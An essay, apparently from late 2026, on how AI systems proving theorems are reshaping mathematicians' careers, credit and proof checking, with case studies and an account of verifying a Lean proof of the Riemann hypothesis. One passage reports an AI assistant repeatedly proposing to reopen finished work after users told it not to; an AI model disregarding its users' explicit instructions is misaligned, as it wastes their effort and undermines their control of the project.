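# How AI-generated mathematics changes the work, funding and training of mathematicians

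## How research mathematics was organised, and what happened in 2026

Pure mathematics is the study of numbers, shapes, equations and other abstract structures without a particular application in view. Most professional pure mathematicians work in universities and build their reputations on theorems, the statements they have proved. In 2026 AI systems began to solve open problems in the subject faster than mathematicians could check, explain or credit the results. In *The Future of Mathematics*, the logician Jeremy Avigad (2026) recalls telling audiences as late as January that AI had not had a substantial impact on mathematics. By November he was describing a flood of AI-generated papers at the journals, and students unsure what to do.

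Some mathematicians use AI on their own questions, while others now spend time checking and explaining what AI produces. Knowing what the job was before AI helps in judging whether the profession is moving from the first kind of work to the second.

### The job and the career path

Universities employ pure mathematicians to teach and do research. The job also includes supervising PhD students and refereeing, which means reading other people's papers for a journal and judging whether they are correct and worth publishing. Referees work voluntarily and, as Terence Tao (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, get little credit, although the publication system depends on them.

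In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) divide mathematical research into choosing the questions, building the definitions and theories needed to approach them, and proving the answers. They think most of the important work is finding out what the question really is and building a framework for it. Grigori Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture, for example, depended on William Thurston's new way of thinking about geometric objects and Richard Hamilton's mathematics of how such objects change.

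Tao describes five stages of work on a mathematical result. Someone finds a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes it up so that others can follow it. The community then digests and accepts it. Finally, and most slowly, the result enters the textbooks, usually with a better proof than the original. Tao argues that only finding proofs was ever an explicit goal of the community.

Mathematicians also reward whoever proves a theorem first, a custom known as theorem credit, and a career depends on it from the start. A PhD takes roughly three to six years, depending on the country. The supervisor often suggests the first problem, which should be hard enough for the student to learn how to do research but tractable enough to finish. The thesis typically yields one or a few papers, which the graduate uses, along with letters of recommendation, to apply for a postdoc, a fixed-term research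 job lasting one to three years. Many people hold two or more postdocs in a row, often in different countries. During this time they have to publish results that are recognisably their own, since solving a problem suggested by a supervisor no longer counts for much.

Mathematicians then compete for a permanent post. In the United States this usually starts as a tenure-track job, which the university decides whether to make permanent after about six years. Few members of a hiring committee can read a candidate's papers in detail, so they rely on which journals accepted the papers, on recommendation letters, and on whether the candidate has settled a question that others had tried and failed to answer. Each paper matters most to early-career mathematicians, the PhD students and postdocs who have no permanent post.

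Mathematicians produce fewer results than researchers in other sciences. A typical mathematician might pose and answer only a few questions a year, even small ones like those Abouzaid and colleagues collected, whose proofs run to about five pages or less. One good theorem can therefore decide a career. In *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse*, Howlett judges that any one of the summer's AI results would have won a young mathematician a tenure-track job a few months earlier.

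### Proofs, papers and Lean

A proof is an argument that derives a statement step by step from axioms and earlier theorems. A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe, or at least take seriously, but that nobody has proved. No amount of supporting evidence turns a conjecture into a theorem. For example, computers had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis for the first 12 trillion relevant cases (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*), but it remained a conjecture.

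A mathematician with a new proof usually posts it first as a preprint, a public paper that no journal has yet accepted. Most mathematics preprints go to a server called arXiv. The author also sends the paper to a journal, whose editor finds referees to review it. This process, called peer review, can easily take a year in mathematics. The referees read an argument written in ordinary language and symbols, which skips steps that an expert can fill in. Occasionally, a skipped step turns out to be false.

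A formal proof skips nothing. Its author writes it in a computer language strict enough for a program to check every step. Most AI-generated formal proofs use Lean, which is both a language and a checker, and which the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura released in 2013. Here is a very small example. The ordinary statement is "the sum of two even numbers is even", and a version in Lean runs:

```lean
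theorem sum_of_evens (m n : ℕ) (hm : Even m) (hn : Even n) :
    Even (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if two natural numbers, *m* and *n*, are even, then *m* + *n* is even. The remaining lines are the proof. "Even" here means "equal to some number added to itself", so the two `obtain` lines give numbers *a* and *b* with *m* = *a* + *a* and *n* = *b* + *b*. The last line gives *a* + *b* as the number that makes *m* + *n* when added to itself, and `omega`, a built-in arithmetic procedure, confirms it. If any step failed, Lean would reject the file.

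The definition of `Even` comes from Mathlib, the community's shared library of definitions and theorems in Lean. Without such a library, every proof would have to start from the axioms. Lean cannot check whether `Even` matches what mathematicians mean by the word, so a proof could still pass if the library's definition were wrong. A person has to do the statement check, which means comparing the formal statement with the intended one.

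Formal proofs can be far longer than written ones. When an OpenAI model settled a famous problem in geometry in May, its written proof took 18 pages. The Lean version took 1.2 million lines, according to Epoch AI, mainly because the proof used a deep theorem that also had to be formalized. People seldom have the patience to translate proofs on that scale, so AI increasingly does it instead, in a process called autoformalization.

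### The events of 2026

- 5 February: Eleven mathematicians published the ten questions of *First Proof*, whose answers they knew but had never put online, and released the answers on 13 February. In preliminary tests with one attempt per question, Abouzaid and colleagues found that the best public systems struggled with many of them.
- 20 May: OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture of 1946, which concerns how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős expected the maximum to grow barely faster than *n*; the model constructed arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) such pairs for a fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.
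- June: *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) turned the February experiment into a graded test of four AI systems, one from OpenAI and three from academic teams. On seven of the ten new problems at least one system produced a proof that referees passed as it stood or with minor revisions, as Tao reports, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars a problem.
- 19 July: Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions, found by the company's model Claude Fable. The conjecture gave a simple test for when a map built from polynomials has an inverse of the same kind, and the counterexample was short enough for a tweet.
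- 1 August: In OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company presented results on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. It put the cost of the computation that found them at roughly $2,000.
- 8 September: OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that the standard equations of fluid motion can break down. A smooth force, acting on a fluid at rest, can drive its speed up without bound in a finite time. The question was one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million each in 2000.
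- 6 October: OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems; Avigad counts 235 Lean formalizations, some possibly partial. The average result, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, took the equivalent of about three hours of computation by its ChatGPT Pro service.
- 26 October: OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced three more results. One refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, on which computer scientists had based many claims that particular problems are hard to solve. Another established that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. This is half of another Millennium Prize problem; the other half, the "mass gap", remained open. The third result concerned the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and analysis.
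- 20 November: Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics, which concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result that day, one that needs no outside force.

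A list like this favours the successes, because companies decide what to announce. Tao complains that they often leave out the number of attempts, the amount of human help and the computing cost. Two of the entries are better evidence than the rest. In the June test, the ten problems were fixed in advance and expert referees judged the answers. For the October release, the number of attempts is known. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. On those figures, the model made progress on only about one problem in eleven, but Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent.

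With Claude's help, Pagel used Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems to make a rough count of famous problems solved each year. Pagel found about three a year from 2015 to 2025, none with any stated use of AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. Wikipedia is an imprecise source for this, and the 13 include a candidate theory of quantum gravity, which is not a theorem. Still, the count would need large corrections to bring 2026 in line with earlier years.

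### Working with AI and working for AI

None of these events shows by itself what mathematicians now do all day. For that, two terms are useful.

When mathematicians work with AI, they choose the question and lead the argument, and AI helps with parts of it. This was the normal arrangement among the more than 20 mathematicians Understanding AI interviewed for *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, most of them at the profession's international congress in July. They most often used AI to find and learn techniques from unfamiliar fields. Alonso Castillo-Ramirez had ChatGPT construct one example that a larger project needed. Vasiliy Neckrasov, a graduate student at Brandeis University, made the most use of AI, paying $200 a month for an agent that searches the literature, fills gaps in proofs and reviews drafts. But he starts with an idea of the project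 and its methods, and tells the agent which papers to read and which approach to follow.

Working for AI means that a mathematician checks, explains, grades or corrects a result that AI produced. The outside mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof in May and wrote a companion paper to explain it did this kind of work, as did the referees who graded the June test. In October OpenAI described its new manuscripts as a form of "raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. AI companies pay for some of this work, but a professor who spends an unpaid month on a machine's proof is also working for AI in this sense.

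The boundary is not always clear. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes the announcement in which Alpöge wrote of finding the Riemann proof "working with Claude". That phrase does not settle the matter under the definition above, which depends on both who chose the problem and who led the argument.

The telling sign that the profession is moving from one to the other would be mathematicians spending time on AI's results that they used to spend on their own questions. A few mathematicians checking a few famous proofs would not be enough, because mathematicians have always spent time checking other people's proofs as referees. Time-use surveys could show the change directly. A growing share of papers and theses that explain or simplify proofs found by AI would show it less directly. Job advertisements, grants and company contracts for such work would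 also be evidence, especially if the number of posts for independent research fell at the same time.

OpenAI said in October that it plans to fund workshops on understanding major AI results. Tao warns that if AI becomes reasonably good at research mathematics, AI-generated proofs will pile up faster than people can verify them.

On the other hand, if people use an idea from an AI proof on problems they chose themselves, they are still setting the agenda. This had begun by August, when OpenAI could list five papers that followed from the unit distance result. In one of them, Thomas Bloom, Will Sawin and two co-authors showed that another well-known conjecture, the sum-product conjecture, is false for real numbers.

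## Who does what when AI proves a theorem

Someone has to choose the question, find an approach, prove the lemmas (the smaller statements on which the argument rests) and assemble them before anyone can check the proof, write it up or explain it. In 2025, mathematicians who used AI in their research still did most of these first steps themselves. In the best-known results of 2026, people chose the problem, AI did everything from finding the approach to finishing the proof, and people then did most of the checking and explaining.

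### AlphaEvolve and the pattern of 2025

In January 2025 Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University and Terence Tao began working with two mathematicians at Google DeepMind on a system called AlphaEvolve. It suits problems where a computer can score every candidate answer, such as finding the largest object of a given kind. A language model writes programs that construct candidates. The system keeps the programs that score best, varies them, scores the new versions and repeats.

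Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the four mathematicians tried a new problem every day or two and learned to write better prompts as they went. Of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve slightly improved the best known answer on 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano thought an expert could have obtained any one of these results in a few months. The team took a day or two for each, although its members were not experts in many of the fields.

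People also had to work out what the system had found. In October 2025, Jordan Ellenberg, Geordie Williamson and three colleagues used AlphaEvolve on a question about permutations, the ways to order a set of items. It produced about 50 lines of code whose purpose was not obvious. Ellenberg noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of items was a power of two. By studying the short version, the group found that the permutations formed high-dimensional cubes, a structure that nobody had noticed in 50 years and that they had not asked AlphaEvolve to find.

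### First Proof

The February round of *First Proof* gave entrants a week to answer its ten questions using their AI systems. Quanta Magazine reports that the systems solved over half, with varying amounts of human help. The organisers had obtained fewer solutions from public models with a single attempt per question. Human help may explain part of the difference, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind also used internal models that the organisers did not have.

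The June round allowed no human help. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* (Acuaviva and Acuaviva, 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the three academic systems had one attempt at each problem and no further contact with the organisers. The organisers later published the logs, costs and referee reports. The acceptable proofs on seven of the ten problems are good evidence that AI can get from a question to a written proof alone. They don't show that it can choose the question, since each problem had come up in a mathematician's own research.

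### The unit distance proof

OpenAI ran a new general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős's problems, and the unit distance problem was one that it solved. *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model generated the mathematics in one shot. People then improved the exposition with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The idea starts from Erdős's own construction, a square grid. Some distances occur many times in a grid. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a grid point has neighbours at distance √65 in many directions. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 puts all those pairs one unit apart. Erdős got more pairs by choosing numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways.

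Mathematicians can treat the grid points as whole numbers in a larger number system, which suggests trying other number systems. Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians on the paper, explains that this looks hopeless because any one fixed system gives exactly Erdős's bound again. The model used an infinite sequence of larger and larger systems, while keeping the sizes of the numbers in its construction bounded. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often does not work out.

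Two OpenAI researchers asked Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto to check the proof because he knew the relevant number theory. He soon concluded that it was correct. Timothy Gowers also signed the companion paper, but wrote that he lacked the background to assess the proof in detail.

The nine then simplified the argument and made it somewhat more general. For instance, the original proof needed many prime numbers with a special property, and Sawin saw that one such prime was enough. The shorter version fits in a few pages. Victor Wang, another co-author, suspected that people would have been less willing to check a longer one.

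Melanie Matchett Wood believed that the same experts could have found the counterexample in the time they spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to assemble them, since most people thought Erdős was right. On this view, the AI contributed mainly by pursuing an approach that people would have considered a poor use of their time.

### The Jacobian counterexample

Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago suggested the Jacobian conjecture to Levent Alpöge, who gave it to Claude Fable. The result is a map that takes a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to another point in three-dimensional space. Writing *u* for 1 + *xy*, the three coordinates of the new point are:

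- *u*³*z* + *y*²*u*(3*u* + 1)
- *y* + 3*xu*²*z* + 3*xy*²(3*u* + 1)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The Jacobian determinant measures how a map stretches or squeezes space near each point. The conjecture predicts that the map is reversible if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. Here it is −2 everywhere, but the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so one cannot tell from that output which point went in.

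Anyone who knows some algebra can confirm the counterexample by hand. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London told Roytburg (2026), in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, that a computer check in the proof language Lean existed by the time he woke up the next morning. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed it independently in another proof language, Isabelle.

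It is much less clear how Fable found the map. Alpöge's post gave the formula but no derivation. Tao points out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that more than a thousand terms have to cancel for the determinant to be constant, so a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to succeed. Mathew told Roytburg that one could check the answer, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story."

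### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Exponential Time Hypothesis is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of values for *n* true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list, where each condition involves at most three of the variables. Trying every choice takes about 2^*n* steps. Better methods reduce the exponent to a fixed fraction of *n*, and the hypothesis was that no method could make it grow more slowly than in proportion to *n*. Refuting the hypothesis requires an algorithm that does better and a proof that it works.

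OpenAI released such a refutation on 26 October, with a Lean proof. Lance Fortnow, a computer scientist, wrote in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026), which says that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The core algorithm is most of the discovery for this problem, so Anthropic was claiming more independence for its model than a company that says AI filled in a proof. The claim of no human input covers the algorithm but not necessarily the paper.

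### The cases side by side

In the 2026 cases AI did the three middle steps together, so the table treats them as one.

| Case | Choosing the question | Approach, lemmas and assembly | Checking | Writing up and explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve, 2025 | People | AI searched for constructions; people set up the search | Automatic scoring, then people | People |
| *First Proof*, 2026 | People, from their own research | AI, with some human help in February and none in June | People; expert referees in June | AI wrote the proofs; people had already written their own |
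| Unit distance, May | Erdős posed it; OpenAI ran a collection of his problems | AI | People; later Lean | AI wrote a first version; people improved, shortened and explained it |
| Jacobian, July | Mathew suggested it | AI, prompted by Alpöge | People, Lean and Isabelle | Alpöge posted the formula; people explained it later |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis, October (two refutations) | An established hypothesis | AI; Anthropic reported no human input to its core algorithm | Lean, for OpenAI's proof | People posted simpler proofs |

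People sometimes chose only a list of problems for the AI to try, rather than a specific question. Litt says the best autonomous AI results have come from going through whole lists and solving some of the problems, whereas a mathematician picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply.

### Accounts of daily work

Mathematicians who use AI on their own problems describe going through many rounds of prompts and answers. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, then at UCLA, tried to answer a question from 1983 about a method for finding the lowest point of a function. Nobody had proved that the method always settles down rather than overshooting forever. ChatGPT kept giving Ryu false proofs, but some of the steps before the error were correct and useful. He checked each answer and put the good parts into the next prompt. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12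 hours of work over three days, and the full result a few days later. He has since taken a job at OpenAI.

Ravi Vakil of Stanford and two colleagues worked with DeepMind on a problem in algebraic geometry. The AI proved a simple case so clearly that they saw how to handle the general one. They sketched that proof, and the AI filled in the details at their request. Vakil told Quanta Magazine that he did not know whether the idea belonged to the mathematicians or the model. He first said he would have found the proof eventually, then said he wasn't sure.

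*How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes how a group of machine learning theorists used AI to write a 50-page paper in three weeks instead of several months. They already knew the outline of the proofs and gave the AI sketches to complete. About a quarter of the proofs it produced were wrong, and if they missed an error, continuing often led to a dead end. The AI also kept proposing to return to a finished part of the project after they had repeatedly told it not to. It could write complicated working code very quickly, but could also spend hours failing to print the current round of a loop.

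Johannes Schmitt of ETH Zurich says many mathematicians give up on AI because so much of its output is wrong. He puts up with what he calls "this bullshitting model" because he can ignore the bad ideas and use the good ones. Williamson can now run experiments in 20 minutes that would have taken two weeks to run two years ago, though he says most of them don't work. Gómez-Serrano estimated in the spring that he spent about two-thirds of his time using AI.

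All these people were working with AI in the sense defined earlier. Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva, who published in July, gave the AI much more of the argument. They picked five hard problems about Banach spaces, which are spaces, often infinite-dimensional, where vectors have lengths. Two colleagues had proposed four of the problems. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced the proofs without any mathematician telling it which lemma to try next. The Acuavivas then checked and rewrote the arguments, correcting minor mistakes. This was a large job because the section on the fifth problem alone runs to about 50 pages.

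Their project is useful evidence that mathematicians can now work this way, because they used tools that other mathematicians could buy and published as mathematicians, not as a company presenting a model. But they too chose which outputs to present. This is also only one project, so it doesn't show how many mathematicians work this way, and Banach space problems may suit AI better than some others.

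### Failed attempts and unseen help

Tao told Quanta Magazine in the spring that AI had achieved scattered successes among "a big sea of unreported failures." Wood similarly notes that the unit distance result does not show how often AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. OpenAI tested how the model's success rate on that problem changed with more or less computation, but only after it knew the problem could be solved this way. The October manuscripts are an exception because they come with a rough count of attempts.

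Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the failures behind a success. Anthropic published it in August, three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased Claude model to try to prove the hypothesis. It tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself.

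Claude again failed to prove the hypothesis, which says that the important zeros of a certain function, the points where it equals zero, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6% of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2%. Only two of the 60 copies developed the key mathematical ideas. Another 13 contributed to them, 30 tried to find new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments and two helped write the paper. The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model generates. Two mathematicians at Anthropic validated the proof, and two outside experts examined the paper.

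Companies have also mistaken old results for new ones. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice-president posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Live in the Future (2026) recounts that Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing these problems, showed within days that the model had found solutions already in the published literature. The vice-president deleted the post.

Unseen human help is harder to rule out, because the model may have learned the approach from someone's work. Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge had been working on the Navier–Stokes problem with several AI tools, including Codex, before OpenAI announced its proof in September. Avigad notes that Buckmaster credited the strategy to the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of his and Alpöge's progress and adopted their method. Sébastien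 Bubeck of OpenAI agreed that the method was similar but denied that their work had influenced its proof.

Buckmaster had put drafts into Codex throughout the project. Smithsonian Magazine reports that he asked OpenAI whether it had trained the model on them and got no answer, though he said he was not accusing anyone. In a statement that Willison quotes, OpenAI said it had not accessed any specific user's data to solve the problem. It could not rule out that "de-identified data" from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

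### How much steering the AI needs

Some commentators think success still depends on the person instructing the model. In IBM's *AI cracked the conjecture. Humans called the play*, Ambhi Ganesan, who works on AI for the company, attributes the Jacobian result to someone who could steer the model skillfully. Ganesan had no part in the work, but the suggestion is plausible. Roytburg notes that Alpöge had spent a decade using algorithms on this kind of problem. Anthropic has disclosed that the Jacobian prompt included encouragement, which doesn't show how much mathematical direction it also contained.

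Others think people now do little more than prompt. According to Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture*, people only had to tell OpenAI's model not to give up for it to prove the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that if a network stays in one piece whenever a single connection is removed, loops can cover it so that every connection lies on exactly two of them.

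Sumner's experiment is the better test of whether the model needed expert steering, because he could not have supplied the mathematics. His messages were mostly variations on "keep going" and "believe in yourself". He still mattered, because the model had stopped after 650 failures and he told it to try again. But this required no training in mathematics, so expert steering was unnecessary, at least for that result.

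Gowers suggests measuring how much help a proof needs by the shortest set of hints from which an expert could reconstruct it. For the unit distance proof, he thinks the hints would be fairly short. The first is to look for a counterexample, and the second is to generalise the best known construction. Sawin suggested a third, to use number systems of increasing size. Gowers guesses that some celebrated human proofs would need much longer hints, so in May AI may have been strongest on problems whose proofs need only short ones. He did not expect that limit to last. Buzzard told Roytburg in July that AI could not yet produce a delicate 150-page proof, and by November it had produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

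Mathematicians disagree about which steps people will still do. At a press conference in July, Yu Deng of the University of Chicago, who won a Fields Medal that month, said he expects mathematicians to provide new theories and frameworks while AI works out technical details, according to Understanding AI. Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal at the same time, expects AI to become better than people at everything professional mathematicians now do. He points out that people once said AI would never do mathematics, and later that it would never do research.

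People seem to have the clearest advantage in choosing good questions. Buzzard calls machines "abysmal" at it because their questions are boring, obviously true or obviously false. The Acuavivas partly automated this step with a second system that searches papers for open questions and tries to answer them. Claude also reached a result that Sumner had not asked for. But in both cases, mathematicians had already asked the question that the AI answered.

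## Checking whether a machine proof is correct

Mathematicians can check a proof found by AI by reading it, as referees have always done, or by having a program check a formal version. In November 2026 volunteers used programs to certify the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about a day, although nobody could explain the whole argument. A month earlier OpenAI had released hundreds of manuscripts, most of them without formal proofs, and had to withdraw three the next day because of one wrong sign.

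### Reading the proof

Acuaviva and Acuaviva checked ChatGPT's proofs about Banach spaces as a referee would, working from the written text. They read each argument, confirmed that the theorems it cited applied, compared the result with the original problem and rewrote the proof clearly. They kept to one field because the person checking has to know its definitions and literature.

A good referee notices when a strategy cannot work, when a cited theorem needs a condition that the author forgot, or when someone published the same result years ago. Referees also judge whether a result is interesting, which proof-checking programs do not do. Referees are more likely to miss small slips in long arguments. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the startup Axiom Math says it found 96 errors in 47 published papers when it formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem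 whose proof covers tens of thousands of pages. All the errors were minor and correctable, so the theorem still stands.

The time a referee needs depends mostly on the paper's length and difficulty, and for some proofs no reasonable amount of time is enough. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes. The first version had problems, and the repaired proof grew to more than 500 pages. It was not formally checked until November 2026.

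Even a proof's author is sometimes unsure that it is correct. Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist, had "small lingering doubts" about one of his own proofs until a team led by Johan Commelin formalized it. The proof needed only minor corrections, according to a presentation by Lean (2026). Most mathematicians never get this reassurance about the theorems they use. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck" in which no researcher can check everything, so each has to rely on other people's reading.

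### Checking a formal version

In a formal check, Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, tests each step of the proof instead of a human reader, whether a person or an AI wrote the code. A kernel that works properly will reject a proof with a wrong sign, a forgotten case or a misapplied theorem, however long the proof is. But the check establishes only that the proof proves the statement in the code. That statement might be already known, uninteresting or different from the one in the accompanying paper.

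People used to spend years checking a proof this thoroughly. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, says the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack equal spheres, took about 20 work-years. That is 36,000 hours, at 1,800 hours a year.

AI has made formal proofs far easier to produce, but "checked in Lean" can mean less than it seems to. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Kevin Buzzard's blog, sets out four questions to ask before believing such a claim. The first is whether the formal statement matches the theorem in words. Buzzard's example is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ when *a*, *b* and *c* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. The statement looks right but is false in Lean, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³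 + 0³ = 0³.

A mistake that makes the formal statement false would be noticed, because Lean would not accept a proof of it. Accidentally making the statement too easy is more dangerous, because it may then have a valid proof.

Mismatches between the words and the code are common even among careful people. Artificial Wasteland, a website that publishes mathematical results with Lean proofs, used the blog's questions to check its own files. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but the site's *The Footprint Moved* reports that thirteen statements on the site claimed more than the files proved. The site has since corrected the statements.

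### The Riemann hypothesis proof

Alpöge released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis without a paper for referees to read. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, counts 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) adds that the code contains no comments. Alpöge and Claude had also drafted a prose version, but Alpöge did not publish it because it ran past 250,000 pages. At an optimistic ten pages an hour, one referee would need 25,000 hours to read it, or about 14 working years.

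The Lean and Mathlib communities applied four criteria, taken from Buzzard's questions. The formal statement has to be correct, the code has to compile, the code has to prove exactly that statement, and independent checkers have to accept the proof.

People had mostly dealt with the statement already, because Mathlib contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof of it. Under that definition, every complex number *s* at which the zeta function equals zero has real part ½, unless *s* is 1 or a negative even number (−2, −4, −6 and so on).

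In Lean, the clause that excludes negative even numbers is `¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)`. The zeta function is zero at all of these numbers, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros because they have long been understood. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* shows that deleting the clause makes the statement false, because it then covers *s* = −2, where the function is zero but the real part is −2 instead of ½. Anyone checking the definition has to know that the hypothesis excludes these zeros.

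The clause about 1 changes nothing because Mathlib's zeta function happens to be nonzero there. The true zeta function has no value at 1, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, and Mathlib's version gives about −0.977. If that arbitrary value had been 0, leaving out the clause would have made the formal hypothesis false, because 1 would have counted as a zero off the critical line. David Loeffler's first formal statement did leave out the clause, and Buzzard and Jordan Ellenberg pointed out the problem.

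Suppose someone had added a clause limiting *s* to real numbers. The trivial zeros are the only real zeros of the zeta function, so the altered statement would be true and fairly easy to prove. Lean would accept the proof, and the statement could still be named the Riemann hypothesis in the file. Only someone who compared the definition with the actual hypothesis would notice, which is why people still have to check the statement.

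Compiling the code mainly required computing power. Earlier, when Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and the company lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. He also ran the code in a sandbox, an environment closed off from the rest of the machine, because unfamiliar code could in theory delete his files. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof, and all got the same exported version.

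Next, the volunteers checked that the code proved Mathlib's statement, since any of the 175,187 files could have redefined a term. They wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement. Maier reports that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. The volunteers also searched the code for the word "sorry", which Lean programmers use to mark an unfilled gap, and found none.

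That left the possibility of a fault in Lean itself. In August, Lean's developers had dealt with a kernel bug that could have let a false proof through. The volunteers therefore ran the exported proof through several other checkers, written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, as long as ordinary set theory is consistent.

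The communities declared "full confidence" in the proof on 21 November. Some of the slowest checks were still running the next morning, and Maier writes that Buzzard was waiting for one of them. No check had rejected the proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who documented the checks on a public page, put the chance that "anything is fishy here" at approximately zero.

On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines, more than 200 times shorter than the original. Sutherland built and checked that as well. The two versions use different editions of Mathlib. Some of the underlying definitions differ between editions, and he noted that nobody had formally checked that they were equivalent. So although both versions state the theorem in the same words, a little work remained to check that the statement means the same thing in each.

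### OpenAI's October manuscripts

The Riemann proof was unusually easy to check in one respect, because it concerned a single famous theorem whose definition experts had already examined. OpenAI's release of 6 October covered hundreds of problems, many in specialised areas.

Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), explains that by one paper's own convention a sign should have been −1, but the AI used +1. With the right sign, a count that had to be zero was not zero, so a theorem the proof relied on did not apply. The other two papers failed because they used the same construction. OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts the same day.

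None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. Fully formalizing the proofs would have exposed the error before publication, because Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step. In August OpenAI had formalized the proofs of its ten results and taken responsibility for their correctness. In October it warned readers that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", according to the *OpenAI Math Collection*, a catalogue on Lance Fortnow's website.

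The exact number of October results with formal proofs is unclear. 凤凰网 puts the share of main results with Lean material at about 42%, from roughly 4,000 attempted problems. Buzzard says around 45% of the papers had some Lean code, and Quanta Magazine says about a third of the results had formal proofs. OpenAI's announcement gave no percentage, only "many of the proofs", and left the statistics to its online repository. OpenAI also promised to add formal proofs as it obtained them, which may explain part of the difference. The number of manuscripts can be confirmed from the repository, where EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) found 722 in the first catalogue and 719 after the withdrawals.

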